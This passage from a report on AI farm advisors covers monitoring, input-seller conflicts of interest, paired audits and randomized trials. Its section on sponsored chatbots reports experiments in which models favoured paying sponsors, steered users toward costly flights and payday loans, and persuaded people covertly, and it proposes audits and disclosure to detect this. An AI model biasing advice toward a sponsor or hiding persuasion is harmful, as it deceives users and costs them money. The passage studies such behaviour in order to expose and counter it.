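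The preference makes sense in the earlier fertilizer example. If the farmer sells 1,500 kg of maize for 10% more than the usual $0.25 a kilogram, she earns an extra $37.50 without spending anything. The best dose of nitrogen earns her $57 on average, but she has to risk $86. She also sees the better price on the day she sells, while she may never be sure how much the fertilizer helped.

The kind of platform may have influenced the answers, though. Crop2Cash offers a marketplace and financial services as well as advice, according to GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025), so it may attract farmers who already want help with selling. GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, is also not neutral, because it gave Crop2Cash a grant and is a partner in IFPRI's evaluation.

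Farmers can also value a service that doesn't raise their prices, as they did with the market-price texts in Maharashtra. More intensive help may work better. Takeshima, Maruyama and Yamauchi (2026), in *Market Intelligence, Entrepreneurial Behavior, and Profitability in Agriculture*, studied a program in northern Uganda that took farmer-group representatives to markets to ask traders about prices, quality and demand before the groups chose what to grow. Revenues rose by 20% to 25% and prices by about 20%, without more family labor.

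That program also included training and access to irrigation equipment, and the evaluation covered only 40 farmer groups. Takeshima and colleagues estimate that better market information explains a meaningful share of the gains, but the lottery did not separate its effect from those of the program's other parts. For AI advisors, the most relevant difference from the Maharashtra texts may be timing. A farmer who learns before planting that traders want onions can still choose to grow them. If she learns the price of tomatoes at harvest, she can only decide where and when to sell the ones she has.

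### Records that would reveal a shift early

Operators could use their records to notice a change even if a constant bias keeps them from measuring the advisor's benefit. For example, if farmers always exaggerate how well a spray worked, their reports should still get worse when it stops working. Operators would have to compare similar users over time, because a fast-growing service like FarmerChat may have quite different users from one season to the next.

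Unanswered questions are easy to count. Suppose farmers in a district send 1,000 questions a week and the advisor usually fails to answer 5% of them. The weekly number of failures would vary by chance around 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. A developer who wants few false alarms could investigate only when failures reach 71, about three standard deviations above the average. With only 50 questions a week, the same rule would require 8 failures, or 16% of questions. At the rate at which FarmerChat's Indian users ask questions, a district would need roughly 35,000 users to produce 1,000 questions a week.

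This failure count works only if the advisor reports when it has no answer. The fine-tuned Bengali model almost never did, so its count could fail to rise during an outbreak of an unknown pest.

New pest names can reveal problems that the failure count misses. Staff could use Farm Vaidya's list of local terms as a baseline and check any unlisted word that several farmers in one area start using. Speech recognition can hide such words by replacing them with familiar ones, as when it transcribed mushrooms as mosquitoes, so someone should listen to a random sample of recordings every week.

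Experts could similarly correct a random sample of answers each week. When questions are picked for review, as Digital Green's are, the correction rate may rise because harder questions are being picked. A random sample avoids this problem. Developers could also track corrections separately for each pest and product.

An operator has to call farmers back to find out that a familiar pesticide has stopped working. If a spray normally works for 80% of farmers, about 24 out of 30 should say that it killed the caterpillars. If resistance has reduced this to 50%, only about 15 will, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. Thirty short calls, made a week or two after the advice, could detect a large change while other farmers still have time to use something else. The operator could call again after harvest to ask what the farmer sold, at what price, and whether she still owes money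 for inputs.

The operators discussed here don't appear to publish any of these records regularly, though some publish engagement figures. Precision Development's *Digital Precision Agricultural Extension (DPAE) platform Nigeria* reports that farmers pick up about 72% of its voice calls and listen to about 82% of the message on those calls, so they hear about 59% of the content overall. A sudden fall in these numbers would reveal a technical fault or a loss of interest, but the numbers would stay the same if the advice went out of date.

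Operators have little reason to publish more, because an operator that reports a rising error rate looks worse than one that doesn't check. Funders and governments could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same records from every advisor they pay for. Babu and Ramadugo go further, calling for mandatory transparency and independent audits of AI models used in farming.

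## Evidence on advice from those who sell farm inputs

Independent audits matter most when the company that advises a farmer also makes money from what she buys. Such a company can bias its advice without telling her anything false. If two insecticides would both kill the caterpillars, it can recommend the one with the higher profit margin. It can also leave out a remedy that costs nothing, or tell her to spray now when she could safely wait a week. As in the fertilizer example, a commission can also raise the recommended dose. Real sellers often give farmers bad advice, but it is harder to show that money is the reason.

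### Mystery shoppers in Uganda

In late 2019, researchers interviewed 402 agro-dealers in central and western Uganda, and 97% considered it their responsibility to advise customers. To see what dealers did when they didn't know they were being observed, the researchers used mystery shopping. They trained local farmers to pose as ordinary customers and describe the same problem, fall armyworm in their maize, in the same four sentences. Each farmer bought a pesticide and then answered a questionnaire about the visit.

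Choice of product came up on every visit, but only 26.6% of the 94 shoppers got any other advice without asking for it. That figure mostly measures advice on applying the pesticide and staying safe. The choice of product was often poor too. The shoppers bought 25 brands, only four of which the agriculture ministry had approved for use against fall armyworm. Those four made up 53% of purchases.

Ignorance explains some of this. Only 56% of the dealers held the certificate that Uganda requires for selling pesticides, and fewer than half could say what carbofuran and several other active ingredients are for. One dealer told a shopper that the product had no side effects "unless you drink it", and another recommended cold milk after spraying.

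But many dealers also failed to mention things they knew. When shoppers asked dealers whether the product was dangerous to their health, 79% said it was. Certified dealers knew more about pesticides but were not measurably more likely to offer advice or to sell a less toxic product. With so few visits, the researchers could have missed a difference.

Profit is one possible reason for the silence, since about four in five dealers said pesticides were their most profitable product. Dealers' 12-hour workdays may also contribute, as may the fact that farmers rarely ask about safety. The moderately hazardous products that shoppers bought most often were also the cheapest, at $1.44 on average, while the least toxic cost $1.85, so the prices don't suggest that dealers were simply trying to get shoppers to spend more. However, the researchers did not record margins, so the cheap products may still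 have earned the dealers more.

Researchers could test whether dealers give bad advice because they lack knowledge or because of their incentives by training one random group of dealers and paying another the same margin on every product. If only the second group gave better advice, the dealers already knew enough to give it. One Acre Fund's lime program comes closest to such a test. When it paid field officers a commission on lime, far more farmers bought lime, although the officers presumably knew no more about it than before.

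### Plantix, from free diagnosis to pesticide sales

Plantix, a free app that diagnoses crop problems from photos, seemed to offer farmers an alternative to advice from agro-dealers. A farmer near Hyderabad, India, told the journalist Willmer that traders had sometimes recommended doses that were too high or didn't work, so he had to go back and pay for something else. After he started using Plantix, his cotton yield rose from 20 bags an acre to 30. One good season on one farm is weak evidence that the app caused the increase, but his account shows why independent advice appealed to him.

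The German scientists who launched the Plantix app in 2015, with government support, wanted farmers to use less pesticide. *This app set out to fight pesticides* (2024), Stephen Robert Miller's investigation for the nonprofit news organization FERN in collaboration with WIRED, traces how the company changed. At first the founders promoted prevention and non-chemical remedies, such as garlic tea and wasps that eat pests. But farmers opened the app only when they already had a problem.

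The company raised $1 million from venture capitalists, who wanted fast growth, and moved its focus to India, which has about 150 million smallholders. By January 2018 it had about 300,000 monthly users and had raised another $4.9 million. It tried to sell data about its users' farms, but every buyer wanted different data in a different format, and selling it wasn't profitable.

Until about 2018, Plantix named active ingredients but not brands. The company then began planning Plantix Partner, a marketplace that would let the app identify a pest, suggest a branded pesticide and direct the farmer to a local seller. Alfonso Mateo Penas, the company's only plant pathologist, proposed checks on the diagnosis. The app would have asked about the weather and the planting and harvest dates, and requested photos from elsewhere in the field, because some diseases look alike. The founders decided that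 the checks would take too long and drive away impatient farmers, and Penas left in 2019.

Penas blames the investors. Charlotte Schumann, a co-founder who left in 2018, told Miller that she never saw an investor make a specific demand, but that every round of funding raised the company's goals. Other explanations are possible, because a nonprofit can also worry about losing users who want a quick answer. FarmerChat, which depends on donors, appears to have added clarifying questions only in its second version, in 2026.

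Plantix raised $7.3 million in 2019 and another $5.5 million within a year, some of it from HELM, a German company that distributes pesticides and other chemicals. HELM bought Plantix in 2023.

### Did Plantix take a commission?

Sources disagree about how Plantix made money from pesticides. FAO's *Plantix Crop Doctor*, an entry in the UN agency's database of farm technology, reports that the company took no commission on pesticide sales and made its money by selling image recognition to other companies. It also reports that more than 20,000 retailers were using the platform to supply chemicals to farmers by February 2023.

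FERN reports that Plantix bought pesticides and fertilizers in bulk from manufacturers, including Bayer and Syngenta, and resold them to shops. Co-founder Simone Strey described the business as buying goods, storing them in a warehouse and reselling them. Plantix also offered shops credit of up to 500,000 rupees, according to Krishi Jagran's *Plantix's digital solutions improve small scale farming and agri retail businesses*.

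Both accounts could be literally true, because a wholesaler earns a margin between its buying and selling prices, not a commission. But if Plantix was a wholesaler, FAO's description of its income is incomplete. The distinction hardly matters for the advice, since a margin gives a company the same reason as a commission to want farmers to buy more.

### What Plantix sells in 2026

The Plantix app is still free for farmers. The company now offers businesses its diagnosis software, district-level data on pests and diseases, and a service called Demand Creation. This service shows a company's product to a farmer as soon as the app diagnoses her crop. The advertiser chooses the crop, problem and region, and its product appears three times for each matching diagnosis. Plantix describes the moment of diagnosis as "the highest-intent moment in agriculture", when a farmer is "in crisis".

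In August, HELM (2026) announced that Parijat Industries, an Indian pesticide maker, would acquire an online marketplace for retailers and its database of shops. The marketplace, which HELM doesn't name, is presumably Plantix Partner. Parijat will also work with the Plantix team on marketing directly to farmers and will have exclusive use of certain features.

If Plantix gives up wholesaling, its incentives will change but won't disappear. A wholesaler gains when farmers buy more of anything it stocks. A company that sells advertising by diagnosis gains when its app finds a problem that an advertiser's product treats, and earns nothing from telling a farmer that her crop is healthy. There is no sign that Plantix invents diagnoses for this reason. In the FarmerChat image test, it often gave no diagnosis. But the test covered the Plantix service that developers use in their own apps, so the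 result may not apply to an app that shows advertisements.

Miller's investigation is good evidence that the need for money changed the product. Plantix started naming brands, turned down a safeguard and built a business on pesticide sales. But the investigation is not evidence that farmers got worse advice or used more pesticide. Plantix's recommendations draw on research from a public crop institute, according to GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*. In a 2021 company survey of 416 farmers, one said he had learned to use the right amount of pesticide instead of dumping it on his fields. However, only 20% reported higher production and 17% higher income, and one of the company's investors sponsored the survey.

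A researcher could test the advice directly by comparing what Plantix recommended for the same diagnoses before and after it opened the marketplace, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Advisors run by seed and chemical companies

Plantix started selling inputs only later, but input companies have owned other advisors from the start. Syngenta (2026) reports that its Cropwise Grower chatbot serves over 2 million farmers in India. A farmer can speak, type or send a photo, and the chatbot replies with a diagnosis and product recommendations. When Syngenta added photo diagnosis to the app, it said farmers would learn which Syngenta products to use, according to Punekar News' *Syngenta introduces ‘Crop Doctor’ feature in its Cropwise Grower App*.

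Syngenta claims 95% accuracy for the chatbot but does not explain how it measured this. Even if the figure is right, the chatbot could still be biased. Suppose a Syngenta fungicide and a generic with the same active ingredient both cure a disease, and the generic costs half as much. If the chatbot always recommended the Syngenta product, an expert would mark its answers as correct even though farmers would pay twice as much as they needed to.

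Bayer's FarmRise app has more than 5 million registered farmers, and Bayer also runs a marketplace for seed and other inputs, according to AI Spectrum India's *Bayer expands AI-powered FarmRise platform to reach 5 million Indian farmers*. The app's chatbot, launched in 2025, has handled just over 25,000 interactions, or about one for every 200 registered farmers. Farmers have used the app's check for counterfeit products more than 10 million times. The check may have been available for longer, but the gap suggests that many farmers want a manufacturer's help checking that a product is genuine more than its advice on what to buy.

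No one seems to have published an independent audit of either company's recommendations.

### The case for sellers as advisors

Sellers pay for services that, as the Nigerian choice experiment suggested, farmers mostly can't or won't fund themselves. Plantix says that its business products fund the free app. If a rule against selling to farmers had closed the app, its users might have gone back to the local trader, whose conflict of interest was at least as great.

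Sellers also know what is in stock and what it costs this week, information that a language model trained on manuals lacks. And they may be the first to hear that a product has stopped working. In Uganda, 87% of agro-dealers considered pest resistance a problem. But when researchers asked what to do about it, 34% said they would advise farmers better, while 24% said they would recommend a stronger pesticide. The district data that Plantix sells could also reveal an outbreak early. The company says it detected a tomato virus in 2023 months before it was in the news.

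The need for repeat customers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Suppose biased advice earns a seller an extra m dollars a season, the farmer's future business is worth V, and she notices and leaves with probability d. The biased advice pays if

m > dV

In the fertilizer example, the seller collected an extra $3.30 per hectare. If the farmer's future business is worth $30 to the seller, biased advice is profitable as long as her chance of noticing and leaving is below 11%. She would probably notice a spray that killed nothing, but not a modest overdose. Even an obvious failure can be profitable if she has nowhere else to go. When the traders' advice failed, the farmer near Hyderabad went back to a trader and spent more.

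### What chatbots do when someone pays them

Outside the market for farm inputs, researchers have tested whether AI models favor a sponsor over the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant and told them which airlines were sponsors. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on ten models with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI. On average, the downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%, but the rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. A developer who chooses a model for its price or how well it handles Hindi could get a much more biased advisor without knowing it.

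In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, and then had a user describe money trouble. The ten open models promoted the loans in 96% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. This is worrying for advisors that also offer credit, because a farmer may describe a failed harvest to a service that profits from lending to her.

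These experiments measure how models respond to instructions that favor a sponsor, not how often companies give such instructions. None involved crops. Several of the models are small, and the two from OpenAI are old, though developers of farm advisors often choose cheap models too.

People also follow biased advice from stronger models. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. The study's chatbots ran on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

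| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 27% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% |

Showing sponsored books first made little difference compared with persuading people in conversation. If farmers respond in the same way, a product card beside a Plantix diagnosis may influence them less than a company chatbot that recommends the product in conversation. But placement may matter more to a farmer with a dying crop, who may buy the first remedy she sees, than to people choosing a free book from many they might enjoy.

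Few people noticed the persuasion, and only 15% reported any bias when the chatbot tried to hide it. A survey asking farmers whether they trust an advisor would therefore miss most such persuasion.

### Separating diagnosis from sales

The most direct remedy is to stop whoever diagnoses a crop problem from profiting from the treatment. This is technically easy, because developers can buy a diagnosis from one company and write the advice themselves. Plantix lists both Syngenta, a pesticide maker, and Digital Green, a nonprofit, as customers, so the same software can support both kinds of app.

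But a farmer who uses an independent app still has to buy the remedy. If the app names only an active ingredient, as Plantix did before 2018, she has to rely on the agro-dealer for the product and dose. Ugandan dealers often didn't know the active ingredients in their best-selling brands. The app would protect her better if it also listed the approved brands, the dose for her sprayer and a fair price, so she could show them to the dealer.

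### Telling farmers who pays

Disclosure is cheaper, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In the e-book experiment, sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval implied by the standard errors runs from about 12 points lower to about 1 point higher, so disclosure may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

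The wording of a disclosure may matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to change the minds of 1,500 people in Britain on issues where earlier chatbots had been persuasive. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. An AI farm advisor could say, "The company that runs this service sells the product I am about to recommend." On a voice call, it would have to say this before the recommendation because the farmer cannot see a label.

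Even a farmer who understands the warning can't correct the advice unless she knows what an unbiased advisor would have said. If she discounts all the advice, she may ignore an accurate diagnosis.

### Putting cheaper and non-chemical options first

A comparison gives a farmer something to act on. When Maier and colleagues had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before a recommendation, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Few farmers will know to ask for this. The developer could build the request into the advisor, but one paid by the sponsor has little reason to, so a funder or regulator would probably have to require it.

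The comparison should include doing nothing and remedies that don't require buying anything. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, FarmerChat suggested chemical and organic treatments to an extension agent in central India for a pest on her own farm, and she chose an organic one.

Always putting non-chemical options first could create a new bias. Ugandan dealers described the alternatives as cheaper and safer but less effective and more work. A woman who farms alone may reasonably choose a spray over days of picking off caterpillars. The advisor should give the price of each option, the labor it takes and the likely loss if it fails, and put the one that seems best for her first. On the phone, that may mean describing only two options.

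### Public and donor funding

Public money removes the need to sell products, but it brings other pressures. A government may want its advisor to recommend the inputs it subsidizes even where the soil needs something else, as in Malawi. It may also want the advisor to repeat official advice that is unprofitable to follow, as in Kenya. A donor that pays by the number of users or adopted practices encourages the operator to increase those numbers. A donor that wants to reduce chemical use may favor organic remedies even when they work less well.

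Funders also publicize their successes. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the app, reports that the extension agent's organic treatment worked and that she became a convert. The foundation chose this example, which covers only one farm and has no comparison.

Grants can also run out. Plantix began with public support and turned to investors when it needed more money. A government that wants an advisor to stay independent would have to pay to run it every year, not only to build it.

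### How to run a paired audit

These remedies are easier to enforce if someone checks the recommendations. In a paired audit, an auditor asks a sponsored advisor and an unsponsored one the same question and compares their answers.

1. **Choose the pair.** The best pair is one advisor with the sponsor's instructions switched on and off, but this requires the operator's cooperation or a legal order. Otherwise, the auditor can compare a company's app with an independent one. Syngenta's app and FarmerChat are good candidates because both have used Plantix for diagnosis, though they also differ in ways that have nothing to do with sponsorship.
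2. **Write the cases.** Agronomists prepare about 200 questions and agree on acceptable answers and their costs before they see any replies. Some farmers in the cases should need to buy nothing. In others, a cheap generic should work as well as the sponsor's brand. The sponsor's product should sometimes be the best choice, so that an advisor can't pass just by avoiding it.
3. **Ask as a farmer would.** Like the mystery shoppers in Uganda, the auditors use ordinary phones and don't identify themselves. They send both advisors the same words, photo and location in the same week, and repeat each question because the answers vary.
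4. **Score without knowing the source.** An assistant removes the app's name and replaces brands with their active ingredients and prices. Agronomists then record whether the farmer needed to buy anything, whether the product and dose were right, and what the advice would cost her. Someone else checks the original reply for a disclosure.
5. **Compare each pair of answers.** Let b be the number of cases in which only the sponsored advisor recommends the sponsor's product, c the number in which only the unsponsored one does, and n the total. The effect of sponsorship is

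D = (b − c) / n

Suppose that, in 200 cases, both advisors recommend the product in 60, only the sponsored advisor does in 36, only the other does in 8, and neither does in 96. Then D is 14 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 20. The auditor should calculate the average difference in cost in the same way, because a farmer loses nothing if the sponsor's brand works as well and costs no more.

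An auditor who controls the sponsor's instructions can also choose at random which brand is the sponsor, much as the flight experiments did with airlines. If the advisor recommends whichever brand is paying, it is responding to the money rather than the product's quality.

An AI judge can score thousands of answers, but small mistakes in setting it up can reverse the result. Maier and colleagues first gave their judge too little room to reason, so it returned blank verdicts. As a result, the share of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. In another test, the judge could read the models' private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared, and it wrongly marked the models as having disclosed the sponsorship to the user. Agronomists should therefore check a sample of the verdicts, and the auditor should publish the code and the original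 answers.

Existing tests of farm advice would need an extra score for cost. The method that Singh and colleagues developed would not flag advice to use the right dose of an overpriced brand. The rules that Li and colleagues used in Ghana check safety and legality, and an expensive product can pass both.

An audit also goes out of date when the model or the sponsor changes. GPT-4o recommended the expensive flight in 45% of the repeated trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Auditors could measure such a change after the agreement between HELM and Parijat by asking Plantix the same questions before and after Parijat's exclusive features go live, and checking whether Parijat's products appear more often in its recommendations.

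## Randomized trials of AI advisors

An audit can show whether an advisor favors its sponsor, but to learn whether farmers who follow the advice end up better off, researchers have to assign the advisor by lottery and follow households for at least a season. At least five such trials of AI farm advisors were planned or running in Africa in 2026, and none appears to have published results by early December. In the most similar finished experiment, researchers gave an AI business advisor to Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023. On average it made no detectable difference, and weaker businesses did worse with it than without it.

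### FarmerChat in Nakuru, Kenya

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of the trials, which was registered in October 2025 and covers 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County. The team randomly divided the villages into four groups of 150. In one group, the team helps farmers install FarmerChat and advises them on how to phrase questions. In another, farmers watch a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise their aspirations and get them to consider new ways of farming. A third group gets both, and the fourth gets neither.

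The trial uses the video to test whether many farmers ignore good advice because they don't expect a change to benefit them. If so, FarmerChat's better answers might help only farmers who have seen the video. But the trial can reliably detect such a combined effect only if it is about twice as large as the smallest detectable effect of FarmerChat alone.

The main outcomes are farmers' use of extension, their knowledge, the practices they adopt and their ability to make their own decisions. Productivity, income, consumption and food security are secondary outcomes. Farmers began receiving the app in November 2025, and the trial ends in March 2027, after two seasons. Because the researchers measure both adoption and income, they can check whether the proxies that developers rely on rise and fall with household income.

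In spring 2026, the researchers added two smaller experiments within the 300 FarmerChat villages. In 100 of these villages, Digital Green also brings in other villagers. In another 100, users meet to compare experiences and give Digital Green feedback. If that feedback leads to a better app, farmers in every village would benefit, so a comparison between villages would miss most of the gain.

### Extension agents in Oromia, Ethiopia

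A second FarmerChat trial tests whether the app works better through an extension agent. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for 317 villages in the Oromia region, with about 2,600 farmers and one agent per village. In 106 villages, agents learn to use FarmerChat. In another 106, the researchers also encourage agents to introduce the app to farmers who have mobile phones. The other 105 villages are the control group. The trial started in mid-2026 and runs until the end of 2027.

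Comparing the two groups with trained agents lets the researchers estimate what farmers gain when agents also bring them onto the app. An agent can reject a recommendation that doesn't suit the area and pass good advice to farmers without phones. But agents may keep serving the farmers they already visit, so the researchers plan to check whether women and farmers in remote places benefit.

The main outcomes are app use, knowledge, confidence, adoption and productivity; food security and consumption are secondary. Higher confidence is a benefit only if the advice is good, because a farmer who is confident in a wrong dose is worse off than one who still has doubts.

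### How an advisor should describe risk in northern Nigeria

*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a trial of how an AI advisor should communicate risk to farmers. The trial covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 Nigerian villages, which the researchers divided into four equal groups. Farmers in all four groups can use the chatbot through the messaging app Telegram, so the trial can't show whether AI advice is better than none.

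The chatbot recommends a fertilizer package to the first group of farmers and gives a single estimate of what the package will earn. For the second group, it also explains how much harvests and prices can vary and gives the returns in several scenarios. The third group gets the same advice as the second, plus a short video about risk and what they can ask the chatbot. The fourth group gets that advice and plays a game for rewards, in which farmers choose how much to invest in fertilizer and see how the season turns out. The researchers then prompt them to ask the chatbot about the odds.

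The farmers got the video and the game in June 2026, and the trial runs until the end of 2027. The main outcomes include fertilizer use, trust, yield and gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of inputs. The design improves on the earlier Nigerian maize trial, which left out drought risk.

Researchers may still find it hard to tell which group made the best decisions. In the earlier fertilizer example, a farmer with no other income did best with about 29 kg of nitrogen, although 57 kg brought the highest average gain. If the chatbot's scenarios led her to cut her dose to 29 kg, she would earn about $38 less in a good season and $14 less on average. Researchers who judged the advice by yield or gross margin would count this as harm, even though she had made the right choice for her household. They could check for this by looking at who changes their dose. Good advice about risk should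 lead farmers who can't absorb a loss to spend less, and perhaps lead those with savings to spend more.

### Two pilots in Kenya and Uganda

J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya that runs from February 2026 to January 2027. Agripreneurs are local businesspeople who supply farmers with inputs and advice and help them sell their crops. A WhatsApp chatbot answers farmers' questions and sends agripreneurs notifications and summaries to help them see what farmers need. The researchers assign agripreneurs to groups by lottery, so all farmers served by the same agripreneur are in the same group. The pilot compares the full service with business as usual, and the main trial will add a group that gets only the advice.

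That extra group matters because coordination may help farmers more than advice does, as the complaint line for sugarcane growers in western Kenya suggests.

The pilot also involves a conflict of interest because the chatbot advises on fertilizer types and amounts, and one of the partners is the Kenyan arm of OCP, a fertilizer company. If farmers buy more fertilizer, they may have been using too little before, or the chatbot may be recommending too much. J-PAL does not list the pilot's outcomes, but sales alone could not distinguish between these explanations. OCP also runs a soil-testing program in some of the same areas, so the researchers could compare the chatbot's doses with ones based on the tests.

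A smaller pilot in eastern Uganda tests Virtual Agronomist, the WhatsApp service that draws up nutrient plans. *Adoption and Impacts of a Digital Information Technology* (Dulin and Sankar, 2026) describes a plan to run it from March to August 2026 with 360 farmers in 30 villages. In a third of the villages, farmers use the service on their own phones, and in another third a lead farmer uses it for them. The outcomes include yields, revenues and whom farmers turn to for advice. A farmer may copy a neighbor's plan instead of getting her own, which can mislead her if their soils differ. Lead farmers earn money for each plot they register and each feature they use, so heavy use in their villages will partly reflect the payments.

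### Kenyan entrepreneurs with a GPT-4 advisor

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The typical owner was 26 and had a college degree, so the group was younger and better educated than most smallholders. Four in five had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

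Half of the owners got unlimited use of a WhatsApp advisor that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The researchers gave it information about small businesses in Kenya and had it answer each question with three to five suggestions. The other owners got written business guides, so that both groups would feel they had received help. Almost nobody used the guides. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over two months, and 97% answered every survey.

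On average, the advisor changed an index of revenue and profit by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.06 to +0.16. The effect differed between two groups that the researchers had planned in advance to compare. According to the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10% worse with the advisor, while the others may have done more than 15% better.

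Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but acted on different parts of the advice. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise, which lowered their margins or raised their costs. Stronger owners chose ideas that fitted their business. For example, an internet café started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold sodas to waiting customers. Otis and colleagues conclude that the advisor helped people who could already tell good advice from bad.

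That explanation is plausible but less certain than the split itself, because owners were assigned the advisor by lottery but chose which suggestions to follow. Weaker owners may have had too little cash to carry out the tailored ideas, and two months may be too short for lower prices or advertising to bring in new customers.

The result fits the fertilizer example, in which a farmer could correct a biased dose only if she already had a good idea of the right one. It fits less well with the voice service in Odisha, where farmers with low yields gained the most in the first season. The difference may be that agronomists in Odisha chose what each farmer heard, while the average entrepreneur had to pick from nearly two dozen suggestions. A trial of an AI farm advisor could test this explanation by giving some farmers a single recommendation and others a list.

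Averaging profits in dollars can hide such losses even more. Suppose the stronger half of owners earn $200 a month each and the weaker half $50. If the stronger half gains 15% and the weaker half loses 10%, average profit rises by 10%, although half of the owners are poorer.

### What researchers have learned since

The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about what a current model would do. A better advisor might ask about the owner's costs and competitors before suggesting a price cut. No one appears to have repeated the trial with a newer model. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests adding human coaches helps, and that the service is "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting most people.

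*Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, provides some evidence that users need help applying AI. Firms that learned how others had reorganized their work around AI found 44% more uses for it. But these startups have little in common with a poultry farm or a market stall.

Newer projects in Africa have mostly measured use. The International Labour Organization's WhatsApp business advisor had 838 users by July 2026, but Tsipursky's *Africa’s Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (2026) points out that the figures don't show whether their profits rose. The charity GiveDirectly offered a chatbot to 832 Rwandans who were also receiving cash grants of about $1,000. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that recipients used the chatbot for matters ranging from market prices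 to family conflicts, and that its answers were less useful in more rural places. GiveDirectly has not yet measured incomes but plans to compare recipients who get only cash with others who also get the chatbot.

### How many farmers a trial needs

Older digital services raised yields by about 4% on average, according to the review cited by Cole and Fernando. To detect a difference of δ between two equal groups, a trial needs

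n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

farmers in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of yields. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If yields vary by 50% of their mean and the true gain is 4%, each group needs about 2,450 farmers.

This assumes that farmers are independent, but those in the same village share soil, rain and prices, so the tenth farmer there adds less information than the first. With m farmers per village and a correlation r between their yields, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many farmers. With ten farmers per village and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 4,650 in each group.

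The sample-size calculation also assumes that everyone offered the advisor uses it. If only 30% do, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain among farmers offered it drops from 4% to 1.2%. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the average gain, so it would be about 11 times as large. Each group would then need roughly 52,000 farmers in more than 5,000 villages.

The table applies the same assumptions to four of the trials and shows how large the yield gain among users must be for each trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

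| Trial | Farmers in each group compared | If everyone uses the advisor | If 30% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat, Nakuru | 1,500 | 6% | 20% |
| FarmerChat, Oromia | about 870 | 9% | 29% |
| Risk advice, northern Nigeria | 420 | 12% | 41% |
| Virtual Agronomist, Uganda | 120 | 26% | 87% |

None of these trials could reliably detect a 4% gain. If the Nakuru trial finds no significant effect on yields, FarmerChat may still work, so the range of effects the trial rules out will be more informative than the lack of significance.

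Changes in income are even harder to detect than changes in yield. The researchers in Oromia calculate that they can detect a change in farm revenue of about 21%. Their figures imply that the standard deviation of revenue is about 118% of its mean. With that much variation, a trial would need about 13,600 farmers in each group to detect a 4% change, before allowing for similarities among farmers in the same village or for low use of the advisor.

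They also expect to detect an increase of 3.5 percentage points in the share of farmers who use chemical fertilizer, which is now 45%. That expectation looks too optimistic. The increase is supposed to equal 0.17 standard deviations, but for a yes-or-no outcome at 45%, 0.17 standard deviations is about 8.5 points. The lime texts raised adoption by only about 2 points.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of farmers. Adjusting for each farmer's yield before the trial removes only about 16% of the variation if yields in successive years have a correlation of 0.4. Recruiting farmers who have already shown that they want to use the advisor, and then holding the lottery among them, helps much more, but the result would apply only to such farmers. The two FarmerChat trials also share some researchers and measure similar outcomes, so the teams could combine their estimates, as Fabregas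 and colleagues did with the lime texts.

A trial would need about four times as many people to detect a four-point difference between the effects on stronger and weaker farmers as to detect an average effect of 4%. The split among Kenyan entrepreneurs was large enough to show up in a small trial, but a smaller split among farmers could easily go unnoticed.

### When the advisor changes during the trial

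Unlike a bag of fertilizer, an AI advisor may change during a trial. Digital Green released the second version of FarmerChat, which asks clarifying questions, in the middle of the Nakuru trial and around the start of the one in Oromia. By March it was also testing another design, described by Singh and colleagues, in which one model supplies facts and another puts them into suitable words. A trial that spans such changes measures the average effect of several versions, some of which farmers can no longer use.

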